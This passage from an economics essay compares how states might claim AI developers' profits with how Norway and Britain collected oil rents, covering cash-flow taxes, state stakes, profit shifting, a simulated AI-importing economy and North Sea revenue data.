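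Oil-producing states can avoid this problem because nobody may drill without a licence, and the state can take a paid-in stake each time it awards one. Lund suggests that a state could increase its share of the profits by taking larger stakes in new licences, while leaving the tax on existing fields unchanged. Founders don't need a licence to start an AI company, so the state has no similar opportunity to buy in.

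## Whether AI profits can be reached as oil profits are

A state that licenses an oilfield is selling something it owns, so it can set its price in taxes, shares or both before the company spends anything. An AI developer makes its own product. The public has some claim to the text and images used to make it, but the companies copied most of that material before anyone set a price for it. A government that now wants part of the profit has to take it from the companies' existing owners.

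### How a model differs from an oilfield

If high taxes drive oil companies away, the oil stays in the ground and the government can offer better terms later, though the delay reduces the value of the rent. For a field containing $10 billion of rent, a ten-year delay at 5 percent interest reduces its value today to about $6.1 billion. If a tax stops a company from training an AI model, there is no rent left to collect later, and a developer in another country may win the customers. This difference is smaller for oil that nobody has found yet, because companies also need a reason to explore.

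An oil platform can produce for decades, so a government that raises taxes on a finished one can collect for a long time before the drop in new investment becomes apparent. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, estimates that leading AI chips become obsolete in two or three years and that developers replace their models about every eighteen months. An AI developer has to decide every year or two whether to pay for another model, so more of its profit is quasi-rent, the return needed to justify the investment, and a harsh tax would reduce investment sooner.

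Rivals also affect the two industries differently. Suppose oil sells for $70 a barrel, one field produces it for $20 and another for $65, and the world needs both. The cheaper field earns $50 a barrel above its costs, and rivals can't copy the field. Now suppose a business values a task at $100 if the best AI model does it and at $90 if a free model does it, and either model costs $5 to run. The owner of the best model can charge at most $15, because at any higher price the business would use the free one. After running costs, the owner earns $10. If the free model improves until its work is worth $98, the owner earns $2. A developer's rent therefore depends on its lead over the next-best model, and that rent can disappear even as AI becomes more useful.

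An oilfield can't move, but a developer can run the same model in Oregon or London and serve British customers equally well from either. Customers mostly stay where they are, and so do data centres once built. These are the closest things AI has to an oilfield, but a tax on data centres is a tax on investment, and users bear part of any tax on sales.

### Who was making money in late 2026

Nvidia, which sells chips, made by far the largest profits. It earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 25, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Its gross margin was 74.8 percent, so goods it sold for $100 cost about $25 to produce, before research and overheads.

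| Business | Quarterly revenue | Quarterly profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | $65.3 billion profit, after tax |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion operating loss |
| OpenAI | $10.0 billion | $13.5 billion operating loss, counting pay in shares |
| SpaceX's AI business, including xAI's Grok | $7.6 billion | About $0.4 billion operating profit, combined with the rocket business |

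Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, attributes the return to a loss mainly to expensive short-term contracts for computing power. The company also recorded $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. Excluding those charges and pay in shares, its profit margin was 15 percent.

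OpenAI is much further from making a profit. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports adjusted operating losses of $10.1 billion in the second quarter and $10.9 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The internal documents that Lichtenberg described in June projected a loss of $14 billion for all of 2026. The losses in these two quarters alone total $21 billion, though the numbers may not be strictly comparable because companies measure losses in several ways.

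xAI now belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose AI business also leases computing power to Anthropic and Google. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, gives an operating profit of $2.79 billion for the whole group and $2.37 billion for its satellite internet business. That leaves only about $420 million for AI, rockets and everything else. The AI business spent $16.4 billion on equipment and buildings in the same quarter, more than twice its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

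Established cloud companies, which lease computing power, are in a stronger position. Amazon's cloud business reported an operating profit of about $46 billion on sales of about $129 billion in 2025, though much of that came from ordinary storage and computing rather than AI. Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, so all three would also receive some of any future rent those developers earn.

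Not all of Nvidia's profit is lasting rent. Some may reflect a temporary shortage of chips, and some comes indirectly from investors covering the developers' losses, so chip sales would fall if those investors stopped paying. The analyst Craig Moffett, cited by EconoTimes, argues that SpaceX's data centres need customers outside the technology industry. But even after subtracting the operating losses of OpenAI and Anthropic, roughly $51 billion of Nvidia's profit remains for one quarter.

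A claim on the developers alone would therefore have missed nearly all the money. A 50 percent Brown tax would have required the Treasury to pay OpenAI more than $5 billion for the quarter, if the company's cash flow matched its adjusted loss. A tax without refunds would have collected nothing from OpenAI and little or nothing from Anthropic. Altman's plan for the leading developers to hand over 5 percent of their shares has the same gap because it leaves out chipmakers, which the Sanders bill includes.

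Unlike the developers, Nvidia also distributes cash to its shareholders. It returned $28.1 billion in the quarter through dividends and share buybacks. A state that owned 5 percent of Nvidia and sold just enough shares to keep its stake at that level would have received about $1.4 billion.

The profits could still move to the developers. Anthropic is building its own infrastructure to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity, so it may keep more of each dollar of revenue later. If so, a stake in a developer bought today would pay off, while a tax limited to chipmakers would not reach the developers' profits.

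A tax on developers alone would also encourage groups such as Google to move profits between their businesses. Google could charge its AI business a high price for computing power and report the profit in its cloud business. A rent tax on the whole supply chain would remove that incentive, since the group would pay the same rate on both businesses. It would also let the Treasury offset developers' refunds with what it collected from chipmakers.

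Published accounts would be a poor basis for such a tax. Anthropic reported a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of this was an accounting adjustment related to its financing, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). In the third quarter, the adjustment arose largely because notes that investors can convert into shares had risen in value. A cash-flow tax would exclude the adjustment, whereas an excess-profits tax that counted it as a loss could exempt Anthropic for years because its investors had made gains.

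### Whether competition will pass the gains to users

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, argue that innovators earn rents only where something such as scarce talent, patents or the advantage of moving first restricts entry. Without such barriers, customers receive the gain through lower prices.

Prices are already falling. Dina attributes part of OpenAI's growth to aggressive price cuts. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 3.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers a company needs to run a model on its own computers. Wossnig cites a venture capitalist's estimate that about four in five start-ups using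 downloadable models build on a Chinese one.

The rent could survive falling prices. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year despite price cuts. The company has committed to spend $895.4 billion, about thirteen years of revenue at its current rate, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Few newcomers could match that, so the market may end up with two or three developers that no longer need to cut prices. If revenue falls short of expectations, however, the committed money will go to suppliers and shareholders will be left with losses.

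Korinek and Stiglitz expect that in the long run the gains will go to owners of things that can't be reproduced, such as land. Growiec and colleagues expect them to go to owners of machines. If Korinek and Stiglitz are right, the oil comparison becomes useful again, because land can't move and taxing it doesn't reduce its supply. Under either theory, a state with shares only in AI developers would own the wrong asset.

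### How profits leave a country

Suppose British customers pay an AI company $1 billion a year, and serving them costs its British subsidiary $400 million. The subsidiary makes $600 million before paying for the right to use the model. If a sister company in a low-tax country owns the model, the subsidiary can pay it a licence fee of $570 million. Britain lets companies deduct such fees as a cost, so it taxes only the remaining $30 million.

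The prices that companies in the same group charge each other are called transfer prices. Tax law generally requires companies to set them as if the two sides were independent, but officials have few comparable sales to check because developers rarely license their best models to outsiders on similar terms. A group can also move the rights to a model before anyone knows whether it will succeed, when even an honest valuation would be low. Some of the fee for using the model is legitimate, since the company did pay to develop it elsewhere, but it is hard to decide how much.

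A developer may not need the subsidiary. Wossnig says that British and European customers of companies such as OpenAI sign contracts with an Irish company or the American parent, so the income never enters a British company's accounts.

The table shows what Britain would collect each year from the $1 billion of sales. It assumes a 25 percent British corporate tax, a 15 percent tax on the licence fee abroad and no further tax in the United States. The amounts from shareholdings are calculated after these taxes.

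| British claim | Without the licence fee | With the licence fee |
|---|---|---|
| 25% corporate tax | $150 million | $7.5 million |
| 2% tax on sales | $20 million | $20 million |
| 5% of the British subsidiary | $22.5 million | $1.1 million |
| 5% of the parent company | $22.5 million | $25.4 million |

A shareholding withstands profit shifting only if the state owns part of the parent company. The parent's shareholders gain when the group pays less tax, so a British fund would earn slightly more while the British tax office lost $142.5 million. If the state owns part of the local subsidiary instead, the group can shift profits out of the state's reach as easily as it avoids the corporate tax. Oil differs here too, because the local project owns the right to the valuable asset and the state can take its share there.

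A tax on sales is hard to avoid because companies can't move their customers abroad as easily as their licence agreements. Britain already charges 2 percent on the revenue of large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces, and could extend the tax to AI. A token tax at the point of sale, the kind that INET Oxford's *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration* proposes to study, would also depend on where customers are. OpenAI would owe either tax even while it was losing money.

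Lawmakers would also have to define a sale carefully. Dina notes that Anthropic counts the full amount of sales through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 and the cloud company passes $80 to the developer, the developer might report either $100 or $80, depending on its accounting method.

The global minimum tax makes profit shifting less rewarding but does not end it. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that multinationals with revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15 percent in each country where they operate. In the example, moving $570 million from Britain to a country with no profit tax would once have saved the group $142.5 million. With the 15 percent minimum, the move saves $57 million. If the low-tax country charges its own top-up tax, it normally has first claim on the extra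 revenue, so Britain still collects only $7.5 million.

The minimum also has a large exception for groups with American parents, which include most of the leading AI developers outside China. Under an agreement of January 2026, these groups can avoid the top-up taxes that other countries would charge on profits earned elsewhere, although a low-tax country can still charge its own top-up tax on profits earned there.

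A destination-based cash-flow tax would resist profit shifting and, unlike a sales tax, would not tax companies that make a loss. Britain would tax sales to British customers, deduct costs that arose in Britain, and ignore payments abroad. If the $400 million of costs arose in Britain, a 25 percent rate would raise $150 million whatever the licence fee. Republicans in the House of Representatives proposed a similar tax in 2016 but dropped it the next year after opposition from importers.

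### Countries that host no frontier developer

Countries such as Britain and France would have to buy any shares they wanted in American developers, as several governments have already done through state funds. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, the Qatar Investment Authority and Singapore's GIC have invested in Anthropic, and Norway's oil fund has long held a large position in Nvidia.

A country that buys much of its AI from abroad can use shares in the developers as insurance, because their profits may rise along with its AI bill. If British customers supplied 4 percent of the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic, Britain would have to own 4 percent of both companies to get an equal amount back as a shareholder. If each company were worth $1 trillion, those stakes would cost $80 billion.

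Taxing sales requires no capital but risks a trade dispute. Wossnig recounts that between 2019 and 2021 the United States investigated digital taxes in countries including France, Italy and Britain, decided on 25 percent tariffs and then suspended them. Canada and India have since dropped their digital taxes. If the American government owned part of OpenAI, it would have another reason to retaliate, because a foreign tax on the company's sales would reduce the value of the government's shares.

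### A simulated economy that imports its AI

Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, built a simulation to test what a country like Britain could do. It follows 2,000 households over 600 periods while robots take over routine work and AI takes over office work. It records who receives every payment and who owns every asset, so he can track who ends up owning the country's capital. A foreign company supplies the AI and charges a licence fee that includes a rent equal to about 13 percent of national output.

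Without a tax, the foreign company uses the rent to buy British shares and eventually owns 69 percent of the country's capital. The ordinary corporate tax collects almost nothing, because firms deduct the licence fee and competition removes the rest of the profit.

| Policy | Revenue, share of output | Government's net worth, in years of output | Foreign ownership of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0% | 0.9 | 69% |
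| 15% robot tax | 1.5% | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% digital levy, with the money saved | 3.7% | 2.8 | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees, with the money paid to residents | 4.0% | 0.9 | 40% |
| Robot tax and digital levy together | 5.2% | 3.2 | 48% |

The digital levy works wherever the company puts its servers. Saving the revenue in a public fund rebuilds the government's finances, while paying it out reduces inequality most but leaves the government no richer. Even with a citizens' fund, a government in a separate experiment without the foreign rent became insolvent when it paid a universal income from a 15 percent income tax. Solvency depended on whether taxes covered the spending, not on who owned the companies.

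The levy taxes more than rent. To raise 3.7 percent of output at a 10 percent rate, it must apply to income worth about 37 percent of output, almost three times the rent. The rest includes money that companies need to replace their computers. When Wossnig lets the foreign company supply less AI in response to taxes, output falls to about 78 percent of its untaxed level. Revenue still rises with the rate, but it is a share of a smaller economy.

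Profit shifting weakens the result too. With both the levy and the tax on licence fees in force, if the company can book more of its rent elsewhere, revenue falls from 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output and foreign ownership rises from 34 to 48 percent. Wossnig therefore recommends stricter transfer-pricing rules. He leaves out the global minimum tax, American retaliation, and tax treaties, which usually cap taxes on licence fees well below 30 percent.

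The high figures for foreign ownership come largely from the basic version's assumption that the foreign company can spend its rent only on British assets. If it instead takes all the rent home as goods, foreign ownership falls to zero, but Britain invests less and output ends up about 30 percent lower. Wossnig considers an even split between the two plausible.

He also assumes that the rent exists and lasts. When he instead assumes that competition from free models and new developers eliminates it, foreign ownership of British capital falls towards zero without any levy, and the government has almost nothing to tax.

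## What Norway and Britain collected from similar oil

Norway and Britain agreed on a border through the North Sea in 1965, and they have since produced similar amounts of oil and gas. Norway taxes the profits heavily and owns part of the fields. Britain has relied almost entirely on taxes since the 1980s, when it sold the state's oil holdings. By 2014 Norway had collected almost three times as much per barrel as Britain. Public ownership explains some of that difference, but tax rates, oil prices and geology explain much of it.

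### How Norway came to use both claims

In 1962 the American company Phillips Petroleum asked for exclusive rights to Norway's part of the North Sea, and the government refused. *The Norwegian state's relationship to the international oil companies* (Nore, 1979) quotes a civil servant who explained that Norway had no rules for such requests because nobody had ever hoped to find oil on the mainland.

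At first, Norway only taxed the oil companies. Under the first licences, awarded in 1965, they paid the ordinary company tax of 41.8 percent and a royalty of 10 percent of sales, which they could deduct from their taxable profit. A company that sold oil for $100 after spending $40 to produce it paid $10 in royalty and $20.90 in tax, or about half of its $60 profit. The royalty made oil unprofitable if it cost between $90 and $100 to produce.

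In 1972 the Norwegian government founded Statoil, a wholly state-owned oil company. Lund describes the privileges Statoil had for the next twenty years. The government gave it shares in licences to help it grow, whatever its record. The other partners paid its part of the exploration costs, an arrangement called a carried stake, which discourages risky exploration. In some licences Statoil's share also rose as the field produced more. At the Statfjord field, the government made the American company Mobil work with Statoil, which eventually took over running it.

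Oil prices rose sharply in 1973 and 1974, and in 1975 Norway added a special petroleum tax to the ordinary company tax.

| Year of change | Ordinary company tax | Special tax | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 41.8% | none | 41.8% |
| 1975 | 50.8% | 25% | 75.8% |
| 1980 | 50.8% | 35% | 85.8% |
| 1986 | 50.8% | 30% | 80.8% |
| 1992 | 28% | 50% | 78% |
| 2022 | 22% | 71.8%, after deducting ordinary tax | 78% |

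The state's growing role did not necessarily hurt the companies. Nore modelled what they and the government expected to earn at each licensing round between 1965 and 1974. The state's share of the expected rent rose, but the companies' expected rate of return hardly changed. The oilfields had become more valuable, so the state could take more and still leave the companies the return that had attracted them. However, Nore's study stops at the beginning of 1975, so it does not cover the further rise of ten percentage points in the combined tax rate in 1980.

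Until 1986 Norway adjusted its tax rates to the oil price, raising them in 1980 and cutting them when the price collapsed. A company that had already invested could therefore expect to lose part of its gain from any lucky price rise. The combined tax rate has changed little since 1986.

By the early 1980s Statoil was earning so much that politicians did not want all the money to pass through one company. In 1984 the largest parties agreed to transfer more than half of Statoil's shares in licences and pipelines directly to the state. These holdings became the State's Direct Financial Interest (SDFI) on January 1, 1985. According to *The government's revenues*, on the government website Norwegian Petroleum, the state pays its share of each field's costs and receives the same share of the income.

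In 2001 the government sold a third of Statoil to investors and set up a state-owned company, Petoro, to manage the SDFI. Statoil is now called Equinor, and the state still owns 67 percent of it.

### Making the tax neutral

In 1986 Norway began to remove the distortions in its system by phasing out the royalty. In 1992 Statoil lost its right to have other companies pay for its exploration, and a year later the government stopped giving Statoil rising shares in new licences. These reforms helped Norway treat all companies alike, as an agreement with the European Union required.

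Newcomers were still at a disadvantage. An established company that spent $100 million on a dry well could deduct the cost from its profits on other fields, so at a 78 percent tax rate the well cost it only $22 million. A newcomer without profits bore the whole $100 million until it found oil, and if it found none, it never got the deduction.

Norway treated companies equally by making newcomers' deductions as safe as those of established companies, rather than by forbidding companies to deduct one field's costs from another's income. From 2002 companies could carry their losses forward with interest, and from 2005 the state refunded the tax value of exploration losses. It also refunded any losses that remained when a company left the industry. Without refunds, a rent tax on AI would put OpenAI in the position that Norway's newcomers were in before these changes.

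The special tax became a cash-flow tax in 2022. Norwegian Petroleum's *The petroleum tax system* sets out how it works. A company first calculates its ordinary tax at 22 percent, then deducts that amount before calculating the special tax at 71.8 percent. On $100 of profit, it pays $22 in ordinary tax and 71.8 percent of the remaining $78, or $56, in special tax. The combined rate is therefore

0.22 + 0.718 × (1 − 0.22) = 0.78

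The special tax rate was previously 56 percent, with no deduction for ordinary tax. The rise to 71.8 percent did not change the combined rate.

Costs are treated almost the same way. If a profitable company spends $100 on equipment, it deducts the full amount from its income for the special tax at once, saving $71.80. It also deducts the $100 from its income for the ordinary tax over six years, saving $22. But paying less ordinary tax reduces its deduction for the special tax, which therefore rises by $15.80. The company saves $78 in total. Because a small part of that saving comes late, the state's share of the cost is worth slightly less than its share of the revenue. As under a Brown tax, companies can't deduct interest when calculating the special tax.

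When an oil company makes a loss, Norway pays it the special tax value of that loss in cash the next year. Having to make such payments has discouraged other governments from adopting a general cash-flow tax. Norway's payments are probably easier to defend than a cheque to an AI developer with no profits, because the oil industry has paid the state enormous sums.

The 22 percent tax still falls on part of the normal return, as it does in every Norwegian industry. Lund explains that the authorities wanted the petroleum rules to be neutral relative to ordinary company taxation, not to no tax at all.

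Norway has not always kept to this principle. In 2020, during the pandemic, parliament feared that companies would postpone investments and leave their suppliers without work. It therefore let oil companies deduct 124 percent of their investments from income subject to the special tax, which was then 56 percent. Together with the deduction from ordinary company tax, this saved them about 91 percent of a project's cost, while the state took only 78 percent of the revenue. Companies could therefore profit from some projects that lost money before tax. The rules applied to investments in 2020 and 2021 and to later spending on projects that companies submitted before 2023, though parliament later reduced the extra deduction from 24 to 12.4 percent.

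Oil companies have stayed on the Norwegian shelf despite high taxes. Lund notes that the number of companies rose from 30 in 2000–2002 to more than 50 in 2007–2011, and that the increase began while oil was still cheap. The number has since fallen to 24, the lowest since production began, according to Petoro. Several companies merged, and large international groups reduced their presence. The combined tax rate was 78 percent throughout, so it explains neither change, although the refunds may have attracted some of the newcomers.

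### Why Norway has a stake as well as a tax

If a paid-in stake and a cash-flow tax are equivalent, Norway could replace the SDFI with a higher tax rate. Lund gives several reasons for having both. The government sets its share separately for each licence and usually takes a larger share of the promising ones. It could not easily do this with a tax that has the same rate for every field.

Suppose one field is likely to yield $10 billion of rent and another $1 billion. The tax leaves private companies with $2.2 billion from the large field and $220 million from the small one. If the state also takes a half share in the large field and none in the small one, the companies keep $1.1 billion and $220 million. Voters may object less to that division, since they regard the oil as national property. The division could also help if some companies require a minimum profit before they will consider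 a field. The government fixes its share when it awards the licence, before anyone knows how much oil there is, so a successful company does not lose part of its reward later.

The stake also gives the state a say in decisions about the field, although voting rules prevent Petoro from deciding alone. Lund thinks voters would not accept the state paying most of the costs without having some influence over how companies spend the money.

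American companies also avoid a second tax bill at home, because the US authorities accept both the ordinary and the special tax as taxes.

Because the tax applies to what is left after the state's direct share, the two claims don't simply add up. If the state owns a fraction p of a field, its total take is

government take = p + (1 − p) × 0.78

When Lund wrote in 2014, the SDFI's share varied between zero and 58 percent. With no direct share, the state takes 78 percent of profit. With 58 percent, it takes 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.78, or about 91 percent. The private companies then keep about $9 of every $100 of profit and bear about $9 of every $100 of cost, so the state loses about $91 of every $100 spent on a search that finds no oil.

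Lund's range leaves out the state's shares in Equinor. If Equinor owned an entire field with no SDFI share, then after tax it would keep 22 percent of the profit, and the state would own 67 percent of that through its shares. The state's total claim would be nearly 93 percent of the profit, counting its share of what Equinor retained.

The state bears a large share of the costs. The Ministry of Energy's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026) estimates petroleum investment at about 283 billion Norwegian kroner (NOK) for the year, or roughly $29 billion. The SDFI was due to invest NOK 35.5 billion of that directly. If companies paid the rest and eventually recovered 78 percent of it through lower taxes, the state would bear about NOK 229 billion, or 81 percent of the total.

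Such high rates give companies a strong reason to report profits abroad and costs in Norway, for example by selling oil cheaply to a foreign subsidiary. To counter such sales, Norway's Petroleum Price Council sets the price that companies must use to calculate their oil tax. The council can look at what independent buyers pay for similar oil, but hardly any such market exists for the best AI models.

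The licences provide another check. Norway awards nearly all of them to groups of companies, and the authorities typically choose the members. If the company running a field overcharged the partnership for its own services, the other partners would lose money too and might object. They would be more willing to pay for a test of new drilling equipment, because they could all learn from it. The high tax rate may even attract such tests to Norway, since the state pays most of the cost.

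### What Norway receives today

The Norwegian state received NOK 664 billion from petroleum in 2025, or about $64 billion. The table breaks this down using the final accounts in the finance ministry's revised budget, *Revidert nasjonalbudsjett 2026* (2026). The SDFI figures are the total minus the other two sources.

| Source of cash | 2025, final | 2026, estimated in May |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and fees | NOK 382.9 billion | NOK 397.4 billion |
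| SDFI, after its costs | NOK 246.5 billion | NOK 262.8 billion |
| Equinor dividend | NOK 34.7 billion | NOK 25.4 billion |
| Total | NOK 664.0 billion | NOK 685.6 billion |

The amount for 2026 may be higher, because the war in Iran has raised oil prices. In May the ministry expected tax of NOK 431.6 billion on that year's petroleum profits. By November the tax authority's estimate was NOK 463.4 billion, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Petroleumsskatten falt til 342 milliarder i fjor* (2026). Companies pay part of each year's tax in the following year, so some of the increase will reach the treasury only in 2027. For the same reason, the treasury received more tax in 2025 than the NOK 342 billion owed on that year's profits.

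Direct ownership supplied 37 percent of the money in 2025, but the state would have collected most of that through tax anyway. If private companies had owned the SDFI's fields and pipelines, they would have paid 78 percent tax on the income, or about NOK 192 billion of the NOK 246.5 billion. The direct stake therefore added roughly NOK 54 billion, or 8 percent of the year's total, and Norway had paid for its share of the investments that produced the income.

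Managing the stake takes few people. Petoro had 79 employees at the end of 2025 and interests in 187 licences, which included about 30 percent of Norway's oil and gas reserves. Other companies run the fields. Equinor buys the SDFI's oil and sells its gas on the state's behalf, so one of Petoro's main jobs is to check that Equinor treats the state fairly.

### Britain sells its oil holdings

Britain also had a state oil company in the 1970s, the British National Oil Corporation (BNOC). Margaret Thatcher's government decided to sell the company's oilfields. In 1980 the Central Policy Review Staff, a group of advisers in the Cabinet Office, warned that a sale worth £1 billion would lower government borrowing at first but reduce the state's income for many years. The advisers thought oil assets were "almost certain to rise in price in the years ahead".

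The British government sold BNOC's production business as Britoil in 1982 for £549 million. British Gas, which was also state-owned, gave up its oil interests. Investors bought most of them as a new company, Enterprise Oil, for £392 million, and the Wytch Farm oilfield in southern England brought in another £210 million. In 1986 the government sold British Gas, including its gas fields. Since then the British state has held almost no direct share in North Sea production.

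These figures come from *Did the U.K. Miss Out on £400 Billion Worth of Oil Revenue?*, by David Manley and Keith Myers for the Natural Resource Governance Institute. The oil sales raised about £1.2 billion, or $3.76 billion in 2014 prices. That is 9 cents for each barrel of oil and gas Britain had produced by then. The total is somewhat too low because it excludes what buyers paid for the gas fields as part of British Gas.

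Manley and Myers call the 1980 warning prescient. It was right in the end, but oil prices fell sharply in the mid-1980s and did not make a lasting recovery until the 2000s. Investors who bought the shares in 1982 paid for a rise in oil prices that many would have waited two decades to see. The proceeds look tiny next to the country's later oil revenue, but to show that the price was too low, one would have to compare it with what those fields earned for their new owners after tax and further investment.

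Britain had more to lose from selling than Norway did. A state that taxes profits at 78 percent gives up only 22 cents of each future dollar of profit when it sells its stake. At a 40 percent rate, it gives up 60 cents. If Britain later cut its oil taxes, the buyers also gained money that the state would have received as an owner.

### $29.80 a barrel against $11

Manley and Myers added up what each government had received since 1971, converted it to dollars at each year's exchange rate, and adjusted it for American inflation. They counted gas in barrels of oil equivalent, each of which is the amount of gas with as much energy as a barrel of oil.

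| Measure, in 2014 prices | Norway | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas produced | 40 billion barrels | 42.8 billion barrels |
| Government revenue | $1,197 billion | $470 billion |
| Revenue per barrel | $29.80 | $11.00 |
| Average selling price per barrel | $57 | $47 |
| Share of output from fields of over 1 billion barrels | 67% | 23% |

The gap is $18.80 a barrel. Manley and Myers attribute $9.10 of it to taxes and $9.80 to the SDFI and Statoil's dividends (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding). They conclude that combining high taxes with direct ownership was a key reason for Norway's success, but that this approach requires stable politics and competent institutions.

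Norway gained less than the $9.80 a barrel by owning oilfields, because most of that money would have reached the treasury as tax if private companies had owned the same fields. If all of it had come from the SDFI, a 78 percent tax on private owners would have raised $7.60, and ownership would have added only $2.20. Statoil's dividends count in full as a gain from ownership, because the company had already paid tax before distributing them. The gain from ownership was therefore between $2.20 and $9.80 a barrel, and probably nearer the bottom of that range if the SDFI supplied most of the money, as it does now.

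This calculation assumes that Norway would have taxed just as heavily without owning anything. Being a partner may have given the state better information about costs, or made voters more willing to refund losses. But Norway introduced the special tax ten years before the SDFI, when the state's only direct ownership was through Statoil, so it did not need the SDFI to impose high taxes.

### Prices, field sizes and the barrels left in the ground

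Norway sold its oil and gas for about $10 more per barrel than Britain did because it produced a larger share of it in years when prices were high. British output peaked in the late 1980s and again in the late 1990s, when oil was cheap. Norway's peaked in 2004. Britain produced 65 percent of its total in years when the average oil price was below $50, compared with 57 percent for Norway.

A higher price does not usually raise the cost of producing a barrel, so nearly all of the extra $10 was rent. Norway's present system would take between $7.80 and $9.10 of it. Britain collected an average of 23 cents per dollar of sales, and at that rate it would have taken $2.30. The price difference therefore explains between an eighth and almost half of the $18.80 gap, depending on the rate used. An eighth is probably too low, because a tax on profits takes more of an unexpected price rise than of an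 average dollar of sales.

Norway's timing was partly deliberate. Nore lists control over production volume among the state's bargaining aims from the beginning, and governments can slow production by awarding fewer licences. But nobody in the 1970s could have known that oil would be expensive in the 2000s. If prices had fallen, the same caution would have cost Norway money.

Norway also had bigger fields, which usually cost less per barrel because companies can spread the cost of platforms and pipelines over more oil. About half of British output came from fields with less than half a billion barrels, compared with a sixth of Norway's. Suppose a barrel from a field of over a billion barrels costs $10 less to produce than one from a smaller field. The share of output from fields that large was 44 percentage points higher in Norway than in Britain, so Norway's average cost would be $4.40 lower.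 With a 78 percent tax on profits in both countries, that difference alone would give Norway $3.40 more revenue per barrel.

Tax policy also mattered. Norway collected about $20 a barrel in tax, or 35 cents per dollar of sales, compared with Britain's 23 cents. Manley and Myers put the gap at 16 cents rather than 12. If Britain had collected 35 cents per dollar at its own selling prices, it would have received about $16.50 a barrel in tax, about 50% more than it did. Some of that increase would have required Norway's cheaper fields, since higher costs leave less profit to tax. Britain's windfall profits levy, introduced in 2022, came too late to affect the comparison.

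Revenue per barrel is also an imperfect measure of success. Suppose a country produces 100 barrels with $30 of rent each and taxes the rent at 80 percent. It collects $24 a barrel, or $2,400. If it then lets companies open more expensive fields and produce another 100 barrels with $2 of rent each, it collects another $160. The country is richer, but its revenue per barrel has fallen to $12.80. Some of Britain's low average may come from small fields that were still worth developing, and lower taxes may have made a few of them possible.

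The comparison must also allow for the public money that Norway risked. Between 1985 and 1988, the SDFI spent $21.4 billion more than it received, in 2014 prices. That was roughly $5,000 for each of Norway's approximately 4.2 million people. To risk the same amount per person, the American government would have to invest about $1.7 trillion over four years. Norway had also invested public money before 1985, but Manley and Myers could not establish how much.

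Norway's investment paid off. If the state had instead earned 5 percent a year after inflation on the $21.4 billion, it would have had about $80 billion by 2014, or $2 for every barrel produced. Income from the SDFI and Statoil came to nearly five times that, even without counting interest on that income. Manley and Myers acknowledge that nobody could have been certain of this result at the time. Oil prices collapsed in the SDFI's second year, so the stake must have looked like a poor decision for a while.

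Two countries are too few to determine exactly how much each of these causes contributed. The comparison does show that a state can take a very large share of oil profits for decades while companies continue to invest, but it is much weaker evidence that the state had to own the fields to do so.

### Why other countries can't simply copy Norway

Experts disagree about whether Norway's system is a model for other countries. Lund quotes the International Monetary Fund, which described it as perhaps the closest to a pure rent tax, and Farouk Al-Kasim, a geologist who helped build Norway's oil administration but saw nothing in its fiscal regime of particular interest to other countries. Lund himself considers neutrality a useful standard, but warns that it is "somewhat unrealistic" to treat the finished Norwegian system as a model.

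His main reason is that a neutral system is expensive and risky for the state, which must bear the same share of costs as it takes of profits. Norway did not do this at first, when it knew little about its oil and was poorer. In 1970 its output per person was 94 percent of the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By 2012, when it was refunding exploration losses in cash, the figure was 179 percent.

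For a poorer country that can't afford or credibly promise such refunds, Lund suggests starting with a neutral tax at a lower rate, or awarding licences slowly. Slower licensing limits how much the state has to risk each year and gives officials time to learn about the industry. It also delays revenue, but Lund thinks the benefits may outweigh the delay, especially since nobody can predict oil prices.

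The United States could afford Norway's system more easily than most countries, and companies would probably trust its promises of refunds. But it would have to start when AI companies were already spending enormous sums. SpaceX's AI business invested $16.4 billion in a single quarter. Under Norway's special tax, the deductions for that investment would be worth about $11.8 billion, and the Treasury would have to pay most of that in cash if the company had too little profit to use the deductions. Norway could limit its exposure by licensing a few fields at a time, but the American government does not decide how many AI models companies train each year.

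## What governments do with the companies they own

Public shares in AI companies can come with votes, board seats and vetoes, which advocates want and opponents fear. State oil companies provide the longest record of how governments use such powers. The closest comparison with AI is the shares in technology, steel and mining companies that the American government has acquired since 2025.

### State oil companies earn less from their oil

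In *Does ownership matter?*, Wolf (2009) compared state and private oil companies from 1987 to 2006, using 1,001 observations that each covered one company in one year. State companies produced less from the resources they used, were less profitable, and pumped a smaller percentage of their reserves each year.

Many state companies belong to members of OPEC, a group of oil exporters that limits production to keep prices up. A company that leaves oil in the ground on its government's orders can look inefficient even if its engineers are excellent. But OPEC can't be the whole explanation, because in a working-paper version of the study, Wolf found that state companies outside OPEC also lagged behind private ones in revenue, profit and their use of labour and capital.

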